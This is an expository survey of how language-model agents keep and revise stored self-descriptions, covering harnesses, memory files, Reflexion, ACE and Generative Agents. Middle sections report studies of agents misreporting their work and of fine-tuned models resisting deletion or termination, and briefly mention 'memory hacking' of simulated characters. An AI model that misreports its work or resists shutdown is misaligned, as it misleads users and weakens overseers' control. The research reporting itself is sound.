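# How language-model agents store and revise descriptions of themselves

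## Why an agent needs stored text about itself

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. Some of the text the model produces is a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop continues until the task ends. People use such agents for programming, research and personal errands, sometimes over weeks. In that time, an agent comes to look like a lasting individual with a name, a history and habits. Almost all of that continuity comes from text that the software saves and later gives back to the model. Saved text about the agent's own identity, history, abilities or rules is a self-description. In several designs, the agent writes or rewrites part of its self-description.

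An agent needs stored text about itself because its model retains nothing from one call to the next. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, describes each text-generation request in its developer documentation as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages again with every new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide for Claude, adds that the earlier replies can be ones the developer made up. The model has no other record of the conversation to check them against.

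Both companies can also store conversations on their own servers. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. Developers then send less data, but the model still works from the text of the conversation, and OpenAI bills every earlier input token (a word or piece of a word) as input again with each new request.

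### How the harness assembles a call

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its files. Usage of the term varies. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but notes that products such as the coding agent Claude Code use "harness" for everything outside the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also uses the broad sense and counts keeping state as part of the harness. The broad sense is more convenient for discussing stored text, because such text passes through both the loop and the scaffolding.

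*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles the model's input. The input starts with a system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, and standing instructions. It then lists the rules on which folders the agent may write to, any extra instructions from the user's settings, the user's own instruction files, the current folder, and finally the user's request. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result and sends everything again, with the earlier input unchanged at the front. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

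A model can give the same sentence about the agent more or less weight depending on where the harness inserts it. The harness puts the system prompt first in every call, and developers train models to give it special weight, as the *Context Constitution* explains. Letta, a company that builds agents with editable memory, addresses this document to those agents. In Codex, each message also has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Codex gives the user's instruction files the user role.

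An agent is also limited by its context window, the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from in training. When a long conversation nears the limit, the harness can replace it with a summary and continue. This is called compaction. Codex does it automatically past a set threshold, and part of the replacement is an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

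Summarising a conversation loses details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an agent told on its first day never to call the production database directly. That instruction may survive the first round of summarising but be gone by the third. A rule that must still apply next month therefore needs to be stored outside the conversation.

Du writes the whole arrangement as two equations:

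$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input at step $t$, $M_t$ is the stored memory, $R$ selects the part of the memory to show the model, $g_t$ is the current goal and $a_t$ is the action that follows. $U$ then updates the memory using the result $o_t$ and any score $r_t$. The weights, $\theta$, have no time index, so only the memory changes from one step to the next. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which stored memory also affects behaviour through retrieved text without changing the weights. The agent's actions determine what it stores, which in turn shapes its later actions, so Du warns that one bad entry can cause trouble for many steps.

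### Identity, experience and rules

An agent's stored text about itself comes in three kinds. Statements of identity, which together make up the agent's persona, describe its name, character, values and manner. Records of experience describe what the agent did and what happened. Rules and procedures specify how it should act.

A record of experience can be checked against a log, and a procedure can be tested by having the agent follow it. A self-description such as "I am a careful engineer" is harder to test, because it is partly a prediction about the agent and partly an instruction to it. Errors in these kinds of text also differ in how much harm they do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, points out that a corrupted skill is far more dangerous than a corrupted fact, because using the skill has consequences outside the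 agent's memory.

Some systems build the division into their files. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an agent with a graph of raw experience, a file named POLICY for how to act, and a SOUL/IDENTITY file for who the agent takes itself to be. The agent writes both files, and the harness inserts them into a new, stateless session each time the agent wakes. Du instead borrows psychology's categories of episodic memory (particular events), semantic memory (general facts) and procedural memory (skills). This scheme has no separate category for identity, which would have to count as semantic memory.

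### An invented example: the broken website

Suppose an agent looks after the website of a small bookshop. The owner asks it to change the checkout page. The agent edits two lines, skips the tests because the change looks trivial, and publishes. The page stops accepting orders until the owner notices and restores the old version. When the session ends, the model retains nothing of this. What the agent does next time depends on what someone wrote down, and the same mishap could be recorded in five quite different ways.

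| Form | What it is | Text it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | A note after a failed attempt, with the cause and a plan for the next try | "I published without running the tests because I had changed only two lines. They would have caught the missing price field. Next time, run them first." |
| Reflection | A general statement that the model draws from its stored records | "I tend to skip checks when a change looks small." |
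| Skill | A saved procedure, in code or in words, that the agent can look up and reuse | "To publish the site: run all tests; stop if one fails; publish to the trial copy; place a test order; publish to the live site." |
| Persona line | Part of the text that states who the agent is | "I am a careful engineer who never publishes untested work." |
| Line in a project memory file | Part of a text file, tied to one code project, that a coding agent reads when a session starts | "Run all tests before publishing. Checkout fails without a price field." |

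The best-known designs for the five forms are Reflexion for the self-critique, Generative Agents for the reflection, Voyager for the skill, MemGPT for the persona line, and the instruction files of coding agents for the project memory file. The five texts overlap in content but apply in different situations. The self-critique helps mainly with another attempt at the same task. The reflection could come up in any work, and it is already partly a claim about the agent's character, not only a record of experience. The line in the project memory file stays with the bookshop's code, where a different agent would read it too. If the skill is a script that blocks publishing after a failed test, it enforces the rule whenever the agent runs it, while the other four texts work only if the model follows them. The persona line is false as a description of the agent's past, because the agent published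 untested work that same day.

### False descriptions and idle ones

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when the evidence against it is in the context window. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file counted as having looked at it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, usually because it claimed a full review and otherwise because it didn't mention the gap. These were reports to users, not stored notes, but if a harness saves a misleading report as a record of experience, the next session starts from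 a false premise.

A subtler error is overstating success, which accounts for 235 claims, or 69.3%, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). One agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a startup test against a stand-in for the real program, and reported that the plugin should start normally, although the test had never touched the real services. The bookshop agent could similarly store "checkout works" after its tests pass, even if no test places an order. A false note may also keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a service always fails with a certain setting and avoids that setting from then on. Du suggests requiring each reflection to cite the episodes it is based on, which would at least let a person check it against them.

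A true and sensible description may still have no effect. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check whether agents' saved code changes complied with instructions in the memory files of real software projects. The study covered 6,541 changes in 268 code repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those that they essentially never followed. The study does not show how much of the compliance the files caused, since an agent might have followed common practice anyway, and it covers only instructions for which compliance is visible in the code.

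Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give a formal account of one way a stored description can fail to affect what an agent does. They break an identity into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint, and call an ingredient active only if it is present in a way that can affect the next inference. A privacy rule that sits unretrieved in a database is stored but not active. Over a stretch of steps, "occurrence" means that each ingredient is active at some step, while "co-instantiation" means that all of them are active at the same step. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse. An agent could have its name in context at one step, its role at the next and its constraint at the third, answer correctly about each, and never act under all three. The bookshop agent might recite the testing rule on Monday, when the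 owner asks about it, and publish on Friday without the rule in its context.

Missing text cannot be the whole explanation, however, because agents also fail to act on text they have. Coding agents load project memory files at the start of a session, yet Voria and colleagues found instructions in them that the agents almost never followed. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recalls a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised models' self-rated agreeableness but barely changed their tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Those models were from GPT-4o's generation and are now old.

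### A file is not an inner self-model

A stored persona file does not show that a model represents itself differently from how it represents anyone else, and the little direct evidence available suggests that it does not. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trained small classifiers to detect character traits in the internal activity of language models, mainly the open model Qwen3-32B. In some conversations the user and the assistant described invented characters; in others each also described itself. The results did not differ between the two, which suggests that these models handle facts about "the assistant" much like facts about any character in the text. The study used one kind of probe on fairly small models, and newer models may differ. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a compatible philosophical view that a persona description can steady a model's behaviour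 while remaining a setting that someone else controls.

A self-description can also be trained into a model's weights. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to, such as the weight file or the running process. The training text contained no preferences or intentions. Even so, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before training, and models trained to identify with the running process resisted its termination 52 points more often. A user with access can open, correct or delete a self-description held only as text, but not one trained into the weights. The text also carries over when the user puts a different model under the same agent, as Letta allows.

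### Four questions for every design

Because the stored text can be inspected and changed, designs differ in what they store, who may edit the text, when the harness reads it back, and how someone can undo a change.

Letta's agents keep their self-descriptions in memory blocks. Each block has a label such as "persona", a text value and a size limit. The agent can edit a block through its tools unless the developer has marked it read-only, a restriction that the software enforces. Many other designs only instruct the agent not to edit a text, and the model may or may not follow that instruction.

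How much a stored text affects an agent depends on when the agent reads it. A persona in the system prompt affects every call, whereas a skill has no effect until the agent looks it up. This matters for identity drift, a term that covers both a change over time in the agent's stated identity and a change in how closely its behaviour matches that statement. An agent that edits its persona a little each week may drift in the first sense without anyone noticing, because each call includes only the latest wording, with no sign that it has changed.

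Rollback is the least studied stage in the life of a stored item. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found only 27 that offered any form of it. They discuss the objection that agents may not need rollback because a wrong preference is easy to overwrite, and they accept it for disposable state. Overwriting a self-description, however, works only if somebody notices the fault and still knows the earlier wording. It also doesn't repair damage outside the file. If the bookshop agent had saved a faulty publishing skill and used it for a month, deleting the skill would not recover the orders lost in that time.

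## Reflexion and self-critiques after failure

In Reflexion, an agent writes a self-critique after each failed attempt at a task and reads it before trying again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed the method as a less compute-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning, which improves a model by adjusting its weights.

One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The actor, a language model with tools, attempts the task. The log of its actions and their results is the trajectory, $\tau_t$.
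2. The evaluator scores the attempt, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$. The score is often just pass or fail. Depending on the task, the evaluator may be a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or another language model.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier critiques, and writes a new critique, $sr_t$.
4. The harness adds the critique to a small buffer, usually with room for one to three. Once the buffer is full, the oldest critique drops out.
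5. The environment resets and the actor starts again, with the buffer in its context window. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

The model writes critiques to a buffer, and the harness discards the older ones as new ones arrive. Neither revises a stored critique, so a bad one stays until newer ones replace it. Shinn and colleagues call these critiques reflections. Each concerns a single task, unlike the broad conclusions that the simulated characters in Generative Agents draw from their memories.

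### A mug and a desk lamp

One of the published critiques comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text commands. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, came to a desk that held both objects, and picked up the mug, but then went to a second desk and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its critique, the agent wrote that it had planned to find the mug first but should have started with the lamp, that the lamp was on the first desk, and that it would go there next time. On the second attempt it went straight to that desk and succeeded.

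The critique describes what the agent did and what it should do in this one room. It contains no claim about the agent's character or general ability. Because the buffer holds only three critiques, this one could influence at most three more attempts.

The critique's diagnosis also looks wrong. In the successful attempt the agent again took the mug before using the lamp, so the order was not the problem. The useful part of the critique was the lamp's location. An agent can evidently benefit from a critique that gives the wrong explanation, so later success is weak evidence that the agent understood its failure.

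### The results of 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran the method on 134 household tasks with GPT-3. The agent wrote a critique when it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. The baseline agent restarted under the same conditions but wrote no critique. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent with critiques solved 130 tasks and beat the baseline by 22 percentage points. The baseline stopped improving after its sixth or seventh attempt.

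Reflexion tested question answering on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With critiques, the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent with access to Wikipedia rose from 39% to 51%. In a separate test, where the model received the relevant passages, critiques improved accuracy by 8 points more than showing the agent its previous attempt. The baseline agents never correctly answered a question on a later try that they had failed on the first. A 2026 experiment did not reproduce this surprising result.

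On programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests, ran its code against them and wrote a critique if any failed. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1% because the agent's tests missed more faulty code. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When faulty code passes, the agent submits it and never writes a critique. A test that wrongly rejects good code does less harm, because the agent can still notice the bad test and keep its solution.

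An ablation on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and critiques separately. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests only, 52% with critiques only, and 68% with both. Critiques alone lowered the score because the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and kept editing it. The differences from the baseline are only four problems each way, but they fit the MBPP result.

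Critiques did not help on WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its critiques contained nothing useful. They concluded that Reflexion fails on tasks that require a lot of exploration. StarChat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. The models in all these tests are several generations old.

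### Correction without an outside signal

The best-known objection to this line of work concerns the evaluator. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that Reflexion's question-answering agent retried only when its answer did not match the correct one, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This setup has little practical use, because someone who already has the correct answers hardly needs the agent.

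Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their answers, first using the correct answers to decide when to stop and then without them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the correct answers, but fell to 89.0% after two rounds without them. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers, but fell to 41.8% without them. Huang and colleagues think the scores fell because the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct, and being asked to look for problems nudged them towards changing it.

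This weakens Reflexion's question-answering results more than its programming results. Running code gives the model information it did not have, and Huang and colleagues recommend using it. Reflexion's Rust ablation supports this, since critiques without tests made the agent worse.

Later work has mostly upheld the objection while finding ways around it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still assumes that models cannot reliably revise their own errors without an external signal. It also describes Tsui's 2025 finding that models correct errors in outside text better than the same errors in their own, and that adding the word "Wait" restores much of the missing ability. Tsui traces the gap to training data with few examples of correction, so more training should help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning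 to teach correction. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that training a model to check itself does not supply facts it lacks. A stronger model also does not necessarily correct itself better. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. That comparison used old models, including GPT-3.5.

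### False critiques and plain retrying

A wrong critique can spoil several attempts, while a wrong answer affects only one. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined existing logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 household tasks where the agent had written at least one critique, half or more of the later critiques nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 critiques in those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its critiques were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the harness showed it the correct task at the start of every attempt.

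Stored critiques were the proven cause of trouble in only two of the 16 tasks. When Dixit and colleagues cleared the buffer before each attempt, the agent solved those two on the first try, whereas it had needed seven and eight attempts with its critiques. It still failed the other 14. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, always named the right object but also solved only two tasks. The most successful remedy was to use ordinary software to extract the failed actions from the log and add them to the prompt for the critique. The agent then named the right object in 86% of critiques and solved three tasks.

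*BenchTrace* (2026) splits a critique into three parts: noticing the error, locating the step where it happened, and explaining the cause. Only critiques that got all three right helped agents avoid the failure later. Critiques that located the step without correctly explaining the cause were associated with more repeated failures.

A critique also has to help the agent more than trying again without one. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent up to six attempts at a task and compared several methods with plain retrying, in which the agent starts over without notes. All methods shared the same first attempt. The table shows the percentage of 100 WebShop requests that each method solved. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE are later methods that maintain a running document of lessons.

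| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrying | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE (adapted) | 59 | 50 | 45 |

Reflexion now helps two of the three models on the task where it failed in 2023. The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano is too large to be chance, but the four-point loss with GLM may well be noise. On MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks, Reflexion again helped the same two models and slightly hurt GLM. The comparison is less fair to the two later methods, which were designed to carry lessons from one task to the next, because Bai and colleagues restricted them to failures on the same task.

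Bai and colleagues also varied how often the agent saw its critiques, using GPT-4o mini on Reflexion's original household tasks. The agent solved 76.1% when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness withheld them a quarter of the time. It solved 15 tasks only with critiques and 13 only by plain retrying. On HotPotQA, agents without critiques improved from 36% to 50% by retrying alone, and agents with critiques ended at 49%. Shinn and colleagues had found no such improvement from retrying in 2023, so some of the apparent learning in later systems may come from retrying.

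A critique narrows the agent's search, which helps if the critique is right. In one WebShop case, critiques kept the agent from finding a solution in all six attempts, while the agent without critiques tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. The problem may be worse on long tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports that Reflexion performed worse than the unaided model on the benchmark with the longest tasks. Critiques can also serve as training material. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote critiques during training, and removing the critique step usually reduced performance more than removing the store of past critiques.

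### ACE and the collapse of a rewritten text

Reflexion's small buffer limits the damage from a false note, because the note disappears when the task ends. Du warns that the same note does far more harm in an agent that runs for weeks. Agents that keep lessons across tasks also need a way to maintain a growing document. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites the whole document after each task.

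In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call context collapse, in which this procedure destroyed a useful text. They were running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. At step 60 the document held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the document into 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no document.

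Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) replaces the document with a list of separate entries, called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short text such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. The same model can fill all three roles in the process. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it, the reflector extracts lessons from the log, and the curator turns those lessons into new entries. Ordinary software then merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no single call to the model can replace the whole text. A person can also delete one entry without changing the rest.

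The collapse was a single case, but an ablation provides better evidence. On AppWorld's standard tasks, accuracy was 63.7% without a playbook and 76.2% with ACE's itemised updates. When the model rewrote the whole playbook each time, accuracy reached only 67.3%, so most of the gain was lost.

An agent with an itemised playbook still needs an outside signal. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, an agent that updated its playbook as it went rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could see the correct answers and fell to 67.3% when it could not. In AppWorld, where the signal comes from whether the code runs or fails, ACE did nearly as well without the answers as with them. Occasional bad lessons did little harm. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues planted harmful lessons at every fifth step, the FiNER agent still scored 76.1%, and it fell below its starting level only when they planted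 them at every step.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise both its lessons and the procedure for writing them. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many trial runs.

### Slow decay

A text can get gradually worse even when sudden collapse is prevented. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They had the model draw lessons from those puzzles and their correct solutions, updating the lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy fell to 54%. When the model instead drew its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one. Both versions used the same correct solutions, so bad evidence cannot explain the difference.

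Stronger agents with full control over their memory showed a milder form of the same pattern. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still 8 points above where it started. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where it started.

ACE sometimes does worse than simpler methods. In household tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, it raised success from 54% to 79%, but putting the raw logs of earlier tasks into the context window raised it to 90%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE did worse than no memory on the household tasks but better than any selection of raw logs on AppWorld.

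To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What the model may do with its lessons | Accuracy on puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with older ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with older ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw logs | 76.6% |

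They mainly blame rewriting in place. But showing the model its older lessons seems to do at least as much harm, since banning edits gained 6.8 points and hiding the older lessons gained another 20. A model that reads its earlier conclusions while drawing new ones appears to carry over their mistakes. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) also suggests that self-written entries grow alike until the agent can no longer retrieve the right one. That cannot explain the puzzle results, because the model there could see every entry.

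Raw logs are not always better than rewritten memory, since they eventually outgrow the context window. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent had to act on twelve facts about a user in later tasks. It acted on 64% of them after rewriting its memory and 8% without rewriting, but the test covered only three histories. Facts about a person may survive rewriting better than lessons about puzzles, whose value depends on knowing exactly when they apply.

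A compromise is to write lessons but keep the logs behind them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to its evidence so that the agent can check whether the lesson fits the current case. If a lesson is bad, someone can also delete it and derive a new one from the linked log, which would be impossible if the lesson had replaced the log.

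## Generative Agents and reflection in simulated characters

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes simulated characters, or agents, that keep their raw records alongside the general conclusions they draw from them. Twenty-five of these agents lived for two days of game time in Smallville, a small town modelled on the video game The Sims. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated each agent's actions and speech, while ordinary software moved the agent around the map and reported what was nearby.

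Generative Agents aimed for believable behaviour. A reflection in Smallville, its simulated town, has to help a character act like someone with a past, rather than help with the next attempt at a task, as a critique in Reflexion must.

### From one paragraph to a memory stream

A person writes one paragraph describing each character. John Lin's says that he runs the local pharmacy and loves to help people, that he lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The harness splits the paragraph at its semicolons and saves each phrase as a separate memory. John therefore starts with ten memories, and the harness adds everything he sees to the list.

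Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream. Each record contains a sentence, the time it was created and the time the harness last retrieved it. Most records are observations of the character's own actions, the actions of others nearby and the state of objects ("The refrigerator is empty"). The stream also includes plans. The model sketches each day in five to eight parts and later breaks them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character who did what seemed right at the moment ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

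An agent's whole memory stream did not fit into the context window of a 2023 model, and Park and colleagues expected that much text to distract the model even if it fit. Summarising everything worked badly. When they asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to a bland answer about event collaborations and cleanliness. When the model was given a selection of relevant records instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

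### How the harness chooses memories

The harness scores every record against the current situation, which serves as the query:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the record. The model rates importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the record is created, with 1 for a mundane event such as brushing teeth and 10 for one such as a break-up. It gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. For relevance, the harness turns the record and the query into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how closely they point in the same direction.

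The harness then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The harness adds the top-scoring records to the prompt until the space runs out.

Suppose Maria, a student, wonders what to give her friend Wolfgang for his birthday. She has only four memory records, and the prompt has room for two. The numbers here are invented.

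| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to query | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is eating breakfast | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |
| Wolfgang is walking down the corridor | 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 + 0.14 + 0.67 = 1.54 |
| Maria is inviting Klaus to the party | 20 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.47 + 1.00 + 0.17 = 1.64 |
| Wolfgang is interested in composing music (a reflection) | 40 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 0.71 + 1.00 = 1.71 |

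The corridor record's raw recency is $0.995^{10}$, or 0.951. The oldest record has 0.818 and the newest has 1, so the corridor record's rescaled value is $(0.951-0.818)/(1-0.818)$, or 0.73. Rescaling moves the oldest record to 0, although its raw recency has fallen by only 18%.

The model receives the reflection, which Maria needs, and the party invitation, which is unrelated to the gift but has a high importance rating. The reflection is only narrowly selected. If the model had rated it 3 instead of 6, its score would be 1.29 and Maria would not remember Wolfgang's interest. The model rates each record once, before anyone knows how it will be useful, and that rating can determine whether the record is ever retrieved. Retrieving a record also makes it count as recent, so it is more likely to be retrieved again.

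### Reflections and the trees they form

In "Generative Agents", Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated sociology student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. With only his observations stored, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. When his memory also held reflections, which are conclusions drawn from observations, he chose Maria, because the reflections included that both of them were passionate about research.

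The harness starts a reflection when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. This takes 76 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8, so characters reflect more often when more happens to them. In practice, they reflected two or three times a day.

The model first reads the 100 most recent records and writes the three most salient high-level questions they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The harness then uses each question as a query to search the whole stream, so it can also retrieve older records, including earlier reflections. The model reads the retrieved statements as a numbered list and writes five insights, citing the numbers of the statements that support each one. One insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The harness saves it as a new record with pointers to its four supporting statements.

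Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form trees, with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements higher up. One of the statements that Klaus's insight cites, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is itself a reflection. He had observed only that he was reading the book. His enjoyment was an inference, but the next prompt lists it among the observations without marking the difference.

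A person can follow the pointers down and find the step where "reading" became "enjoying". The pointers are less useful as a safeguard, because the model picks its own evidence and is never prompted for contradictory records. Du recommends such citations but concedes that the cited episodes may be unrepresentative.

### A self-description that nobody edits

Most of the harness's prompts, whether for planning, reacting, talking or choosing where to go, open with a short description of the character. To produce it, the harness runs three retrieval queries, on the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feeling about recent progress in life. The model summarises the records from each query, and the harness joins the three summaries to the character's name, age and innate traits. In his description, Eddy Lin is a friendly, outgoing and hospitable music student who is excited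 about a new composition and wants to spend more hours on it. The harness caches the description and rebuilds it at regular intervals.

This summary is the closest thing in the design to a self-description. Neither the character nor anyone else edits it, and a manual correction would last only until the next rebuild. The summary changes when the underlying records or their ranking change. A single odd remark probably won't alter it much, but many similar records could, without the character ever deciding to be different.

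Other characters kept suggesting ideas for Isabella's party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. The ideas did not suit her character, but she rarely refused one, and over time her own interests moved towards those of the other characters. When asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the characters too cooperative. This is identity drift in the sense that her stated identity changed, and it happened in less than two days of game time.

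### Who can write, and what it takes to undo

The designer writes the opening paragraph. After that, the harness adds observations to the memory stream, and the model adds plans, reflections and importance ratings. Park and colleagues don't describe any step in which a character rewrites or deletes a record.

A user can influence the characters by walking into town as a visitor, whom they will remember, or by changing an object. For example, if a user declares that Isabella's stove is burning, she notices. A user can also speak to a character as its "inner voice". When a user told John in this way that he was going to run against Sam in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. This wording only makes a character more likely to treat a statement as an order, and doesn't let the user edit the character directly.

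Other characters also write to John's stream, because whatever they say to him becomes one of his observations. Park and colleagues warn that a carefully built conversation could convince a character that something happened when it did not, which they call "memory hacking", but they did not test for it.

To undo John's candidacy, someone would have to remove the user's statement, use the pointers to find and remove any reflections based on it, and rebuild the summary. The pointers make this feasible, but Mei and Eddy would already have the news in their own memory streams, as would anyone they told.

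### The interviews of 2023

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the characters after the two days. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and topics that require a deeper understanding of oneself or others. Each of 100 judges watched a replay of one character's life and could look through its memory stream. The judge then read one question of each kind, each with five answers, and ranked the answers from most to least believable.

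The full design and three reduced versions of it each produced one answer. A crowdworker who had watched the replay wrote the fifth in the character's voice. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. A higher rating means more wins against the others.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
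| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Access to observations added 4.4 points, plans another 1.2 and reflections another 3.0. In one example, Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times but, without reflections, didn't know what he might like for his birthday. With reflections, she proposed books or software for composing music.

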